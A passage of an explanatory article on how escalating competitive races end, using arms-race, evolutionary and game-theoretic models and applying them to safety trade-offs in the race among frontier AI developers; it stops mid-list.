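# How escalating competitive races end, and what this suggests about the race among frontier AI developers

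## What an escalating race is and the ways it can stop

An escalating race is a competition in which each side's increase in effort gives its rivals a reason to increase theirs. Examples include navies that answer every new battleship with a bigger one, predators and prey that evolve to outrun each other, and soft-drink makers that match each other's advertising. The more common name is "arms race", which the evolutionary biologist Pagel (2019), in *Evolutionary arms races*, traces in print to 1936 and the military build-up before the Second World War. Pagel considers the key feature to be that the parties have no absolute goal and each wants only to be better than the other currently is.

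Plenty of competition never escalates in this way. Queller and Strassmann (2018), in *Evolutionary Conflict*, note that faster cheetahs can replace slower ones over generations without any contest between them. The contest begins when two cheetahs go after the same prey. Similarly, a company is racing if its rival's moves change its own, but not if it would improve its product just as fast without a rival.

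The companies that build the most capable AI systems now face the practical question of how such races end. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

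### Why nobody stops alone

The economist Fred Hirsch wrote in the 1970s about goods whose value depends on what other people have. *Progress on Tiptoe*, a 1977 Harvard Crimson article on his argument, illustrates it with a crowd at a circus. One man stands on tiptoe to see better. The people behind him see less, so they do the same. Soon everyone is on tiptoe, their feet hurt, and they can see only about as well as before.

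An example with invented numbers shows why the crowd stays on tiptoe. Suppose each of two spectators gains 3 points from seeing over the other, loses 3 if the other blocks the view, and loses 1 from the effort of standing on tiptoe. If both stay flat-footed, each gets 0. If only one rises, that spectator gets 3 − 1 = 2 and the other gets −3. If both rise, each gets −1. Rising is better whatever the other does (2 beats 0, and −1 beats −3), so both rise and end up worse off than when they began. Neither has a reason to come down alone, because that would mean going from −1 to −3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

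The spectator in this example would stay on tiptoe even if the neighbour came down, whereas Hassabis and Amodei both said they would favour slowing if the others slowed too. Fudenberg and Koh show that one race can contain both situations. In their model, two firms share a risk of disaster that grows as the technology advances. While the risk is small relative to the extra profit, each firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. Once the risk is large enough, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops too. They then keep going because each doubts that the other will stop, and inspection or a believable promise might remove that doubt. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a promise alone would do little because each side would gain by breaking it.

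### Kinds of race

Much of the vocabulary for classifying races comes from *Arms races between and within species* (1979), by the biologists Dawkins and Krebs. In a symmetric race, both sides increase the same trait, as when rival males grow ever larger antlers. In an asymmetric race, one side improves its attack and the other its defence. The standard example is cuckoos and the birds whose nests they use. The hosts have become very good at spotting a foreign egg, though they remain oddly bad at spotting a foreign nestling.

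Dawkins and Krebs also distinguished races within a species from races between species. They thought symmetric races between species were unlikely to be important, because competing species tend to diverge and so compete less. Members of the same species cannot diverge so easily. Dawkins and Krebs suspected that escalation in symmetric races among them, such as contests between males, might even contribute to extinction. Companies selling similar AI models to the same customers look more like members of one species than like competing species.

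In an asymmetric race, selection is stronger on the side with more to lose, which Dawkins and Krebs called the life-dinner principle. *This Week's Citation Classic* (2008), a blog post on their paper, retells their example, in which the rabbit runs faster than the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A fox that loses the chase can still breed next year, but a rabbit that loses cannot, so selection is stronger on rabbits. However, *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) notes that the stakes are more equal when the prey is dangerous, such as when it carries poison, because a predator that chooses badly may also die.

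Races also differ in whether they have a finish line. A race to patent an invention ends when somebody gets the patent, but the crowd on tiptoe has no comparable end point. Economists have modelled AI development both ways. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) sets the finish line at an AI system that surpasses human scientists in every field, and divides a commercial prize among the companies according to when they reach it. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, and a firm's profits keep rising with its own technology and falling with its rival's for as long as both firms continue. It is still uncertain which model fits better. The difference matters because a race without a finish line needs something else to stop it, while a race with one will end by itself and the concern is how much danger the racers run on the way.

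### Six endings, and one that only looks like an ending

Four endings come up most often in discussions of escalating races: a physical limit, resource exhaustion, an external shock and replacement. Races in human history have also ended with a decisive win or an agreed or imposed limit.

| Ending | What stops the racers | In the circus crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | Nature or engineering makes further increase impossible or not worth its cost | Nobody's toes stretch any further |
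| Resource exhaustion | One or more racers can no longer pay for the effort | Calves give out |
| External shock | An event that the racers did not choose, such as an accident, a war or a change of climate | A storm brings down the tent |
| Replacement | A different kind of competitor or product makes the contested trait unimportant | The circus hangs a large screen above the ring |
| Decisive win | One racer gets so far ahead that the others stop | A man climbs on a friend's shoulders and his neighbours give up |
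| Agreed or imposed limit | A treaty, an industry agreement or a law | An usher makes everyone sit |

The biological list overlaps only partly with this one and includes nothing like a treaty. Dawkins and Krebs considered that one lineage may drive the other extinct, which is a form of decisive win. One side may also reach its optimum and thereby keep the other from reaching its own, or both may settle at an optimum together, as flowers and bees seem to have done. Finally, a race may cycle without reaching a stable end.

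Real races can end through a combination of these ways. As a physical limit comes near, each further gain becomes more expensive, and the poorest racer may run out of money first, which hands another racer a decisive win. Some endings only halt the escalation, while others reverse it. When the people in the crowd can stretch no higher, they stop rising but stay on tiptoe, whereas the screen and the usher let them stand flat again. Queller and Strassmann point out that conflicts in general harm winners too. Their human example is theft, where society loses the stolen goods and also spends money on locks, alarms, guards and prisons.

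Displacement occurs when something caps one trait and the race moves to another. If the usher forbids tiptoes, people may come an hour early to get the front places. In biology, Brockhurst and colleagues distinguish escalation along a single line, where each side must exceed the other on one trait, from a "chase" in which the victim keeps evolving something new and the exploiter keeps following. Cheetahs and impalas can each get faster, but as Queller and Strassmann note, they can also compete in agility, alertness, senses, hours of activity and choice of habitat.

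An observer who measures only running speed would see it level off and wrongly conclude that the race was over. It would be easy to make the same mistake with AI. If a rule capped the compute (the chips, data centres and electricity) that a company may use to train a model, training runs would stop growing, but companies could put the same effort into better algorithms. Displacement is not always bad. A race that moved from raw capability to reliability might benefit the public.

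### Underinvestment in safety

Racers underinvest in safety when they spend less on preventing harm than they would choose jointly, or less than society would choose after also counting harm to outsiders. These two standards can give different answers. Suppose each of three companies can adopt a precaution that costs it 10 (the numbers are again invented), and each adoption lowers expected losses by 4 for every one of the three companies and by 20 for the public. No company adopts it alone, since it would pay 10 to save itself 4. If all three adopt it, each pays 10 and saves 12, so they would agree to do so.

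If each adoption instead saved every company only 2, joint adoption would cost each company 10 and save it 6. Even a fully united industry would refuse, although the public would gain 60 from a total outlay of 30. An agreement among the racers can fix the first kind of underinvestment, but fixing this second kind requires someone to represent the outsiders.

Both kinds arise because part of the danger created by one racer's speed falls on others. Gan calls this the hazard externality. In his model, each of N identical companies takes into account only 1/N of the hazard its speed adds. His benchmark is the pace that would maximise the companies' joint payoff. It leaves out consumers and everybody else with something to lose, so it corresponds to the first yardstick and probably understates how much caution society would want. Racing raises the danger in his model even though the share of compute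 that goes to safety research is fixed, because it leaves fewer months for safety knowledge to build up before stronger systems arrive.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an outcome for AI companies much like the circus crowd's, in which all the companies invest less in safety than they would prefer and their relative positions stay about the same.

### The frontier developers in late 2026

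A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sees the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia are also building their own models, and dozens of Chinese companies are close behind, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and ByteDance. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run their trained parameters. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at the level the best publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap in hacking and computer defence. The companies compete mainly on capability,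 but also for the resources to build it and the customers it attracts. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) reported a contest for investors' money, which pays for chips, data centres and talent. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* added business customers and distribution through cloud providers.

### Learning from past races

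We can compare very different races by asking whether the racing stopped or only moved, and what happened to the protection of the racers and of bystanders. The second question is easy to forget because the end of a race sounds like good news. Queller and Strassmann give a warning example from Guam, where birds living without predators had lost their defences, which presumably took resources to maintain, and the brown tree snake wiped them out when it arrived.

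Arguing from past races carries two main dangers, and the first is choosing only famous cases. The Cold War missile build-up is well remembered, but hardly anyone writes the history of two firms that raised their advertising budgets for a few years and then lost interest, so a collection of well-known races will contain too many dramatic endings. It also can't include a race that wiped out humanity, because nobody would be left to record it. The biological record has gaps too. Brockhurst and colleagues report that biologists have documented de-escalation less well than escalation, and Queller and Strassmann concede that many studies of rapid evolution examine only one of the two parties, so it is uncertain whether a two-sided race took place. Dawkins and Krebs declined to claim that most evolutionary change comes from arms races.

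The other danger is to treat evolution as if it could plan ahead. A gene for larger antlers spreads if its carriers leave more offspring in this generation, whatever that does to the species later. Dawkins and Krebs concluded, in a passage that *This Week's Citation Classic* quotes, that ordinary selection can produce a runaway process "which might eventually hasten extinction of the lineage". Stags cannot foresee this and propose a limit, but company directors can, at least in principle. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two rational firms that observe each other perfectly stop by a definite point if the danger eventually outweighs the gain from continuing, because each knows that the other will see it stop and will then stop too.

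The life-dinner principle is one place where the analogy between evolution and AI companies fails. The principle works through which animals survive to breed, over many generations, whereas a chief executive at Google can read the same forecasts as one at OpenAI and decide this week to spend just as much. So we can't infer from the principle that Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on their models, will try harder than Google, which has other businesses. Any claim that they differ in effort needs evidence about the companies themselves.

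Foresight does not guarantee restraint either. In the same model, Fudenberg and Koh's firms race until disaster when each sees its rival's decisions only after a delay and has too little trust in the rival's good sense. Something similar may already be happening. The industry uses "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will not pace itself alone and regards most such measures as useless unless the whole industry adopts them.

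## Mathematical models of when escalation stops

While serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War, the Quaker physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began to write equations for the causes of war. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares their place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand curves in economics. Two rivals hold arms x and y, and the equations give the rate at which each stock changes:

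dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term ky is the first side's reaction to its rival's arms. The term −ax slows the side's arming in proportion to the arms it already has, an effect Richardson attributed to fatigue and expense. The constant g is grievance, which would make the side arm even if neither side had weapons. A negative g represents good will, as Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova (2025) explain in *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability*. For the second side, l, b and h are the equivalents of k, a and g.

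### When Richardson's race settles

Arms stop changing when x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl). The rivals approach these levels if ab is greater than kl and move away from them if it is smaller. If the first side permanently adds one unit, the second eventually adds l/b units in reply, and the first then adds k/a units for each of those. Each round of replies therefore multiplies the increase by kl/ab, so the increases shrink toward zero only if kl/ab is below 1, which requires ab to be greater than kl.

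If a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 1, then ab is 1 and kl is 0.25, and both sides settle at 1.5/0.75 = 2 units. If they start with nothing, each has about 1.3 units after two years and just under 2 after ten. If a and b are 0.4 instead, so that each side feels the burden of its arms less, ab is 0.16, which is less than kl, and neither side settles. Starting again from nothing, each has 17 units after ten years, 64 after twenty and 191 after thirty.

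Good will does not always prevent a runaway race. If g and h are −1 in the second example, the formula gives a level of 10 for each side, but this level is a tipping point. The rivals disarm if they both start at 9 and race if they both start at 11. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, quotes Richardson's opinion that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions "is really only defensiveness". Two AI companies could likewise sincerely prefer a slower pace and still race, if they have already built a lot and react strongly to each other.

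The same condition appears in biology. *Vertical transmission does not always lead to benign pathogen–host associations* (Shillcock, Úbeda and Wild, 2023) models a pathogen that evolves to do more or less harm and a host that evolves to clear it faster or slower. The two settle if the product of their reactions to each other is below 1. Above 1, there is again a tipping point. Both de-escalate on one side of it and escalate on the other, sometimes without limit in the model.

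Small changes to Richardson's model can change the ending:

- **Reacting to the gap.** Richardson also tried a version in which each side reacts to the difference between the two stocks. It always settles. With the numbers of the runaway example, both sides stop at 2.5. A wish to stay a fixed distance ahead only adds to g, so the race still settles, though at a higher level. Richardson thought this version inadequate because arms races do occur.
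- **A third racer.** Smith notes that every pair among three countries can be stable while the trio is not. If a is 1 and k is 0.6 for everyone, a pair settles because 1 exceeds 0.36. In a trio, each side reacts to two rivals at once, and the combined reaction of 1.2 is stronger than the brake.
- **Delay.** *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) shows that a slow enough reaction can turn a steady level into a cycle of build-up, fatigue, détente and new fear.

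Richardson tested his equations on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He assumed that the two alliances had the same coefficients and plotted the yearly increase against the total. The points lay close to a straight line, whose slope implied that k exceeded a by about 0.73 per year, well past the point where the model predicts a runaway race.

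This is a good fit, but there were only four points, and Smith explains that even a longer series might not show that the countries were reacting to each other. Spending can also grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, or because both are responding to a third. Smith reports that most surveys find only limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan seemed to follow one from 1962 until it broke down in the late 1990s, at about the time both went nuclear. Similarly, if spending on data centres rises together at several AI companies, they may be reacting to each other, or they may all have found investors willing to fund them.

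Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They contain no budget and no decision to go to war, so we can't use them to predict how a runaway race ends. Richardson suggested that it would end in war, and Smith adds that it could in principle end in bankruptcy.

### Why trees are taller than they need to be

Evolution also proceeds without deliberation, but models of it usually include benefits and drawbacks explicitly. Falster and Westoby (2003), in *Plant height and evolutionary games*, treat height as a game in which a plant uses resources to build and maintain a stem, and the light it gains depends on how tall its neighbours are. Morris, Lundberg and Brown (2016), in *On strategies of plant behaviour*, put the best height slightly above that of the neighbours. Trees would grow taller for ever if stems took no resources, but the resources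 needed for extra height rise until they outweigh the benefit.

Suppose a tree gains 10 extra units of energy a year by being one metre taller than its neighbours. The first metre of stem uses 1 unit a year, the second uses 2, and so on (all these numbers are invented). Growing the ninth metre is worthwhile because it uses 9 units and brings in 10, but the tenth would use as much as it brought in. The trees therefore stop at nine metres, which may be far below the height at which they could no longer get water to their tops. Each stem now uses 1 + 2 + ... + 9 = 45 units a year. If trees of equal height each collect 50 units a year from light, whatever that height is, each has 5 left for making seeds, compared with 49 if they had all stopped at one metre.

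Falster and Westoby conclude that the vertical structure of the world's vegetation is inefficient for plant growth and results from races for height. A forest of short trees would produce more, but the first tall mutant would shade the others. So this race stops without becoming less wasteful, because all the trees must keep putting resources into their height.

### Evolving to extinction

The same race would kill the trees if they had slightly less light. Suppose each tree in a stand of equal height collects 40 units instead of 50. At eight metres, the stem uses 36, which leaves 4 for seeds. A nine-metre mutant collects 50 and uses 45, which leaves 5, so it out-reproduces its neighbours and its descendants take over. Once every tree is nine metres tall, each collects 40 but needs 45 for its stem, so none can reproduce. A shorter tree would do still worse because it would be shaded.

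*Competitive games among plants*, a web page presenting an example by Farrior (2014), describes the same sequence, in which taller plants invade one after another until none can reproduce. It also shows that this can be avoided if each plant has some territory of its own, because a taller plant then partly shades itself and gains only half as much. With the numbers above, the stand would stop at four metres, with 30 units left for seeds. The danger therefore depends on how much of a racer's gain comes from its rivals. AI companies whose customers rarely switch could take fewer customers from each other, so they would have less reason to escalate.

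As some real trees die, the survivors get more light, and Kisdi, a mathematical biologist, notes that escalation may halt because falling numbers relax the competition. Escalation usually leads to extinction only if the population passes a point of no return. *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) models consumers that live on a resource that cannot recover once it becomes too scarce. Harder harvesting always benefits the individual, so it spreads. The resource shrinks gradually at first and then collapses, and the consumers die with it. The paper cites a proof that selection cannot drive a population extinct through a smooth decline, so a steady trend in a race of this kind gives little assurance that a collapse won't follow.

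The idea goes back to two papers that Matsuda and Abrams published in 1994. One modelled competition in which the larger individual wins, so size can evolve upwards until the population dies out. The other modelled prey that adjust their foraging under threat from predators, and *Evolutionary suicide of prey* (Vitale and Kisdi, 2018) describes it as the earliest example of self-extinction. These prey die out by becoming too timid to feed themselves. Vitale and Kisdi proved that they cannot die out by foraging more, so this famous case is not an escalating race in the ordinary sense.

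Escalation can end in extinction, but Buckingham and Ashby's survey of 219 theoretical papers, *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* (2022), found that rising costs and bodily constraints can instead lead to a stable level, a lasting mixture of types or a cycle. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that self-extinction occurs in many ecological models but that empirical researchers have paid it little attention.

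### Contests for a prize

Plants compete below ground for nutrients, and Morris and colleagues assume that each plant's share of the nutrients equals its share of the roots. Economists use the same formula to model lobbying and research, and call this model a Tullock contest after Gordon Tullock. Each rival's chance of winning a prize V equals its share of the total spending, and the losers do not recover what they spent.

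Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If you spend x and your rival spends y, your expected profit is Vx/(x + y) − x. Another pound is worth spending as long as Vy/(x + y)² is greater than 1. Two equal rivals therefore each spend V/4, and n equal rivals each spend (n − 1)V/n².

| Rivals for a prize of 100 | Each spends | All spend together | Each one's expected profit |
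|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |

With more rivals, each one spends less, but together they waste more of the prize. Escalation also stops by itself. If one of two rivals spends 10, the other's best reply is about 22. The best reply to 22 is just under 25, and the two stop at 25. Above 25, the more one rival spends, the less the other should spend in reply. The best reply to 36 is 24, and the best reply to 100 is to spend nothing. A company that could commit itself to an enormous budget might therefore win because its rivals would choose not to compete.

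The amounts change if a small advantage in spending has a large effect on the chance of winning. Morris and colleagues represent this for trees by raising each competitor's spending to a power α. Two equal rivals then spend αV/4 each, so at α = 2 they use up the whole prize. At the same α, the formula for five rivals would have each spend 32 for an expected return of 20, so some of them would do better to stay out. Spending also rises in proportion to V. If investors come to believe that the AI prize is ten times larger, this model implies ten times the spending for the same chances of winning. (Laboratory tests of whether people spend what the formula predicts come later.)

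### The war of attrition

Rivals in a Tullock contest choose their spending once. In the war of attrition, a model the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced in the 1970s, they choose how long to stay in. Two rivals each pay c per month while both remain, and the one that stays longer wins the prize V.

Suppose the prize, V, is worth 100 and each month of competing costs each side c, which is 10. If both rivals were certain to quit after three months, either could win the whole prize by staying slightly longer. So in the equilibrium where the rivals behave alike, each quits at random at a rate of c/V, which is about a 10 per cent chance per month. One more month then costs 10 and brings a 10 per cent chance of winning 100, so staying and quitting are equally good. The contest lasts five months on average and costs each side 50. Since each wins half the time, the average profit is zero. Money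 already spent doesn't affect the choice, so a rival is as willing to continue in the tenth month as in the first.

The contest can end much sooner if one side has more resources and both sides know it. Suppose one side can pay for six months and the other for nine. The richer side will stay, because outlasting the poorer one costs at most 60 and wins 100. The poorer side should see this and quit immediately. If neither knows the other's budget, both may carry on until one runs out of money. A company that sells shares publishes audited accounts, which might therefore shorten a race if they convince a weaker rival that it will lose.

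### When a laggard gives up

Models of patent races add a finish line, so one side can fall too far behind to catch up. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole showed in 1983 that a tiny head start can be enough to end the competition. When progress depends only on accumulated effort and each company can see the other's position, the leader can match any increase in the follower's speed and still arrive first. The follower expects to lose however much it spends, so it drops out, and the leader can slow down. The four economists also found that the follower stays in if it can leapfrog the leader. This can happen when the leader learns of the follower's effort only after a delay, or when a breakthrough at an intermediate stage can reverse their positions.

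Luck also keeps a trailing competitor in the race, at least for a while. Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize of 100, and each spends 10 a month and makes an average of one breakthrough a month, at random times. The leader needs only one more breakthrough to win.

| Breakthroughs the other laboratory still needs | Expected profit from continuing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45 |
| 2 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 3.75 |
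| 4 | Negative, so it gives up |

These figures hold both laboratories' effort fixed. Harris and Vickers let it vary in a 1987 model with several stages and uncertain progress. They found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap closes. A race would then be most intense when the rivals are level and would slacken when one pulls well ahead.

It is hard to know how far behind an AI company must be before it should give up. Rivals can study the models that leading companies release, and the best open-weight models trail the leaders by only a few months. These conditions look more like those in which laggards stay in the race. But catching up helps a follower only if there is still a prize left to win.

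### Arming when war is possible

These rivals cannot attack one another. Fearon's draft paper *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) adds this option. In each period, two states decide whether to buy another unit of arms. After seeing the other's choice, each decides whether to attack. Arms accumulate from one period to the next. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least m times as many arms as the defender, and the loser is eliminated.

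Two equal states that value conquest enough to be dangerous, and care enough about the future, build until neither could win by adding one unit while the other adds none. They stop at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(m − 1), where m is the ratio of units a state needs to win. If m is 1.5, they stop at three units each, because three units are enough to defeat two, but four are not enough to defeat three. If m is 2, they stop at two units each, and if m is 3, they stop at one. As m approaches 1, the stopping point rises without limit and the race becomes permanent.

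The states may also decide that such a long build-up isn't worth it. In a version of the model where having more arms makes victory more likely but not certain, Fearon compares two military technologies. With the first, states that begin unarmed build three units each and live in peace. The second gives a bigger advantage to the side with more arms, so each state needs six units to be safe. Unarmed states would then rather fight at once at even odds, although states that already have four or five units would build the rest. The risk of war comes from the expected cost of the race. Between equal states, the build-up itself does not make war more likely.

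Unequal states are less predictable. Fearon considers a greedy state that wants territory and a neighbour that wants only security. The neighbour arms to deter an attack, but if it were certain to arm, the greedy state would have no reason to arm too. Neither can be sure what the other will do. Usually the neighbour arms, the greedy state doesn't, and the race ends. In one of Fearon's examples, the chance of war is 0.5 per cent at the start but rises to 46 per cent if both states have built one unit of arms.

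Fearon finds no role for arms control in preventing the build-up. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the victim of a broken agreement can retaliate, but in this model the victim may no longer exist. Talks could still help states reduce large arsenals if, for example, defence became easier and arms were costly to maintain. Better monitoring would help too, because the level at which the build-up stops depends on how much a state can build before its rival reacts. AI companies can't invade each other, so the model fits them only if a temporary lead could become permanent. In that case, a promise to pause would be worth little without a way to notice quickly when a company resumed.

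In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe extend a later model by Fearon. In their model, peace requires more arms as attack becomes easier, until war is the only outcome. They find that states fare worst when attack is neither very easy nor very hard, where deterrence is expensive and wars are long.

### What each model leaves out

| Model | How the race can end | Excluded by assumption |
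|---|---|---|
| Richardson | Settles where fatigue balances reaction, or grows without limit | Budgets, winners and deliberate choices |
| Plant height | Growth stops where another metre costs as much as it gains, possibly far below the greatest height a tree could reach | Agreements |
| Self-extinction | Exhaustion of the whole population | Foresight and agreements |
| Tullock contest | Spending stops when another pound returns less than a pound | Running out of money |
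| War of attrition | One side concedes or runs out of money | Raising the monthly effort |
| Patent race | A decisive win, by finishing first or by discouraging the rest | A race with no finish line |
| Fearon | Mutual deterrence, or a war that one side wins | Bankruptcy |

An external shock can start or restart some of these races, for example when a new weapon changes Fearon's m, but none of the models includes an accident that frightens the racers into stopping. None includes replacement either, because height, arms and patents keep their value throughout. We therefore can't take the models as evidence that these endings are rare. The models also leave out harm to anyone outside the race, and none lets a racer choose between going faster and being more careful.

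## Models of AI races that include safety

In the models so far, racers could only choose how much to spend. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) also lets them give up safety for speed, and economists have since built on it. In its model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

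Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with e = 0 does not care which team succeeds, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster and so has a strong reason to win.

### How much safety the winner skips

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the danger in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Balancing these effects, each team chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure is above 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and five teams choose s = 0.2.

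If all teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety depends on its lead. To overtake a leader ahead by Δ, the second team must accept a safety level Δ lower than the leader's. The leader therefore cuts its safety to Δ/e, the point at which overtaking is no longer worth the extra danger to the second team. With e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 takes an 80 per cent risk of disaster, and one ahead by 0.8 takes a 20 per cent risk.

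The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity makes the race more dangerous. More teams do too, except that they can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, because weak teams take the most risk and are then less likely to win. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

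These teams choose once and never see how their rivals respond. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, a 2020 paper, the race has many rounds, and the risk of disaster grows each time the winner skips precautions. But each team in it either always complies with safety precautions or never does, so no team can reward a rival's caution with its own. (People who play an AI race in the laboratory can, as the next section describes.)

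### Compute, capability and safety knowledge

Gan models three companies during a "takeoff period", which starts when an AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when an AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability (F) rises from 0 to 1 over this period. At full speed, each company puts 50 per cent of its compute into capability research, 5 per cent into safety research and the rest into serving customers. Each company's total compute doubles every six months.

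Capability grows at the rate φ(F) × √(xK), where K is total compute and x is the share used for capability research. Quadrupling research compute therefore only doubles the pace. But φ, the productivity of research, rises tenfold during the period because better models help with it. As a result, a company takes about 15 months to get halfway and about 3 more to finish.

Safety knowledge, S, grows by 0.086 a month. The monthly rate of catastrophe, called the hazard, is:

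hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger of using a model of a given capability, and the other term is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the hazard at every later level by 0.36. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the period. At full speed H is 1.39, so the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

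If the company delays, it knows more about safety by the time each capability arrives, but it also spends longer with each dangerous model. Gan calls the net fall in H from one more month of delay the "value of a month".

### Separating the contest from the hazard externality

In the model, a catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the value of all three. If they avoid one, each keeps its business and one also wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning the prize. A company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning it, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level.

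If the companies acted as one, a month's delay would reduce their value by 0.25 per cent because the money would come later. They would accept the delay if it lowered H by at least 0.25 percentage points. A company acting alone requires three times as much, or 0.75 points, because of the hazard externality. It would also fall behind in the contest for the prize, which adds another 7.5 points. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if that lowers H by about 8.3 points, 33 times what the united industry would require.

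| | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule on research | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the risk attributed to the contest depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 63 of the 69 points that the common rule would remove. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6 per cent, a reduction of only 27 points. The two forces multiply each other, so neither order is the right one. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65 per cent of the 69-point reduction to the contest.

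Research would continue even at a share of 0.06 per cent. Compute would grow almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, so by the end this share would exceed all the compute the companies had at the start.

Requiring more safety research without limiting speed achieves much less. If every company gives 25 per cent of its compute to safety, racing companies put the other 75 per cent into capability research and stop serving customers. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent when the same safety share is combined with a common rule on speed. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House Accord, a September 2026 pledge that covers safety audits but not speed.

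### What Gan assumes

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, as does the judgement that strict safety regulation would cut the risk to 40 per cent. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half their compute into research, and then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The model therefore isn't evidence that companies race this hard.

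If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent instead of 75 per cent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, and the contest accounts for 44 per cent of the gap on average. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 per cent, no contest strength fits the assumed research share, because the other incentives alone push companies past it. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks below that threshold, at 5 to 10 per cent, though Gan argues that an estimate for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate.

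The fit also fails if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months. The same danger is then concentrated in fewer months, so hurrying through them avoids more of it. If Gan instead keeps the contest at its original strength, companies race at the maximum research share of 95 per cent when the takeoff takes 9 or 12 months.

The most important assumption is probably that safety research produces useful results before the stronger models exist. If S never grew, delay would only add months of exposure, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. People who disagree about pacing may disagree about whether this assumption holds.

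### When two firms race for ever

In Gan's model, companies fix their research share at the start. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than the firms can advance. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm is above the threshold, and it ends both firms' profits. The firms can race at top speed or move along the threshold, where they are safe.

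Suppose that progress at top speed raises a firm's own profit by 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 15 per cent, and that the threshold rises at half of top speed (the numbers are invented). There are then three possibilities:

- **Danger below 2.5 per cent a year.** Racing together instead of pacing together adds half of 20 − 15, or 2.5 points, to each firm's yearly profit growth. This outweighs the danger, so lasting restraint is impossible.
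- **Danger between 2.5 and 10 per cent.** Both firms would be better off pacing, but against a rival that always races, racing adds half of 20, or 10 points. Permanent racing and permanent pacing are both possible.
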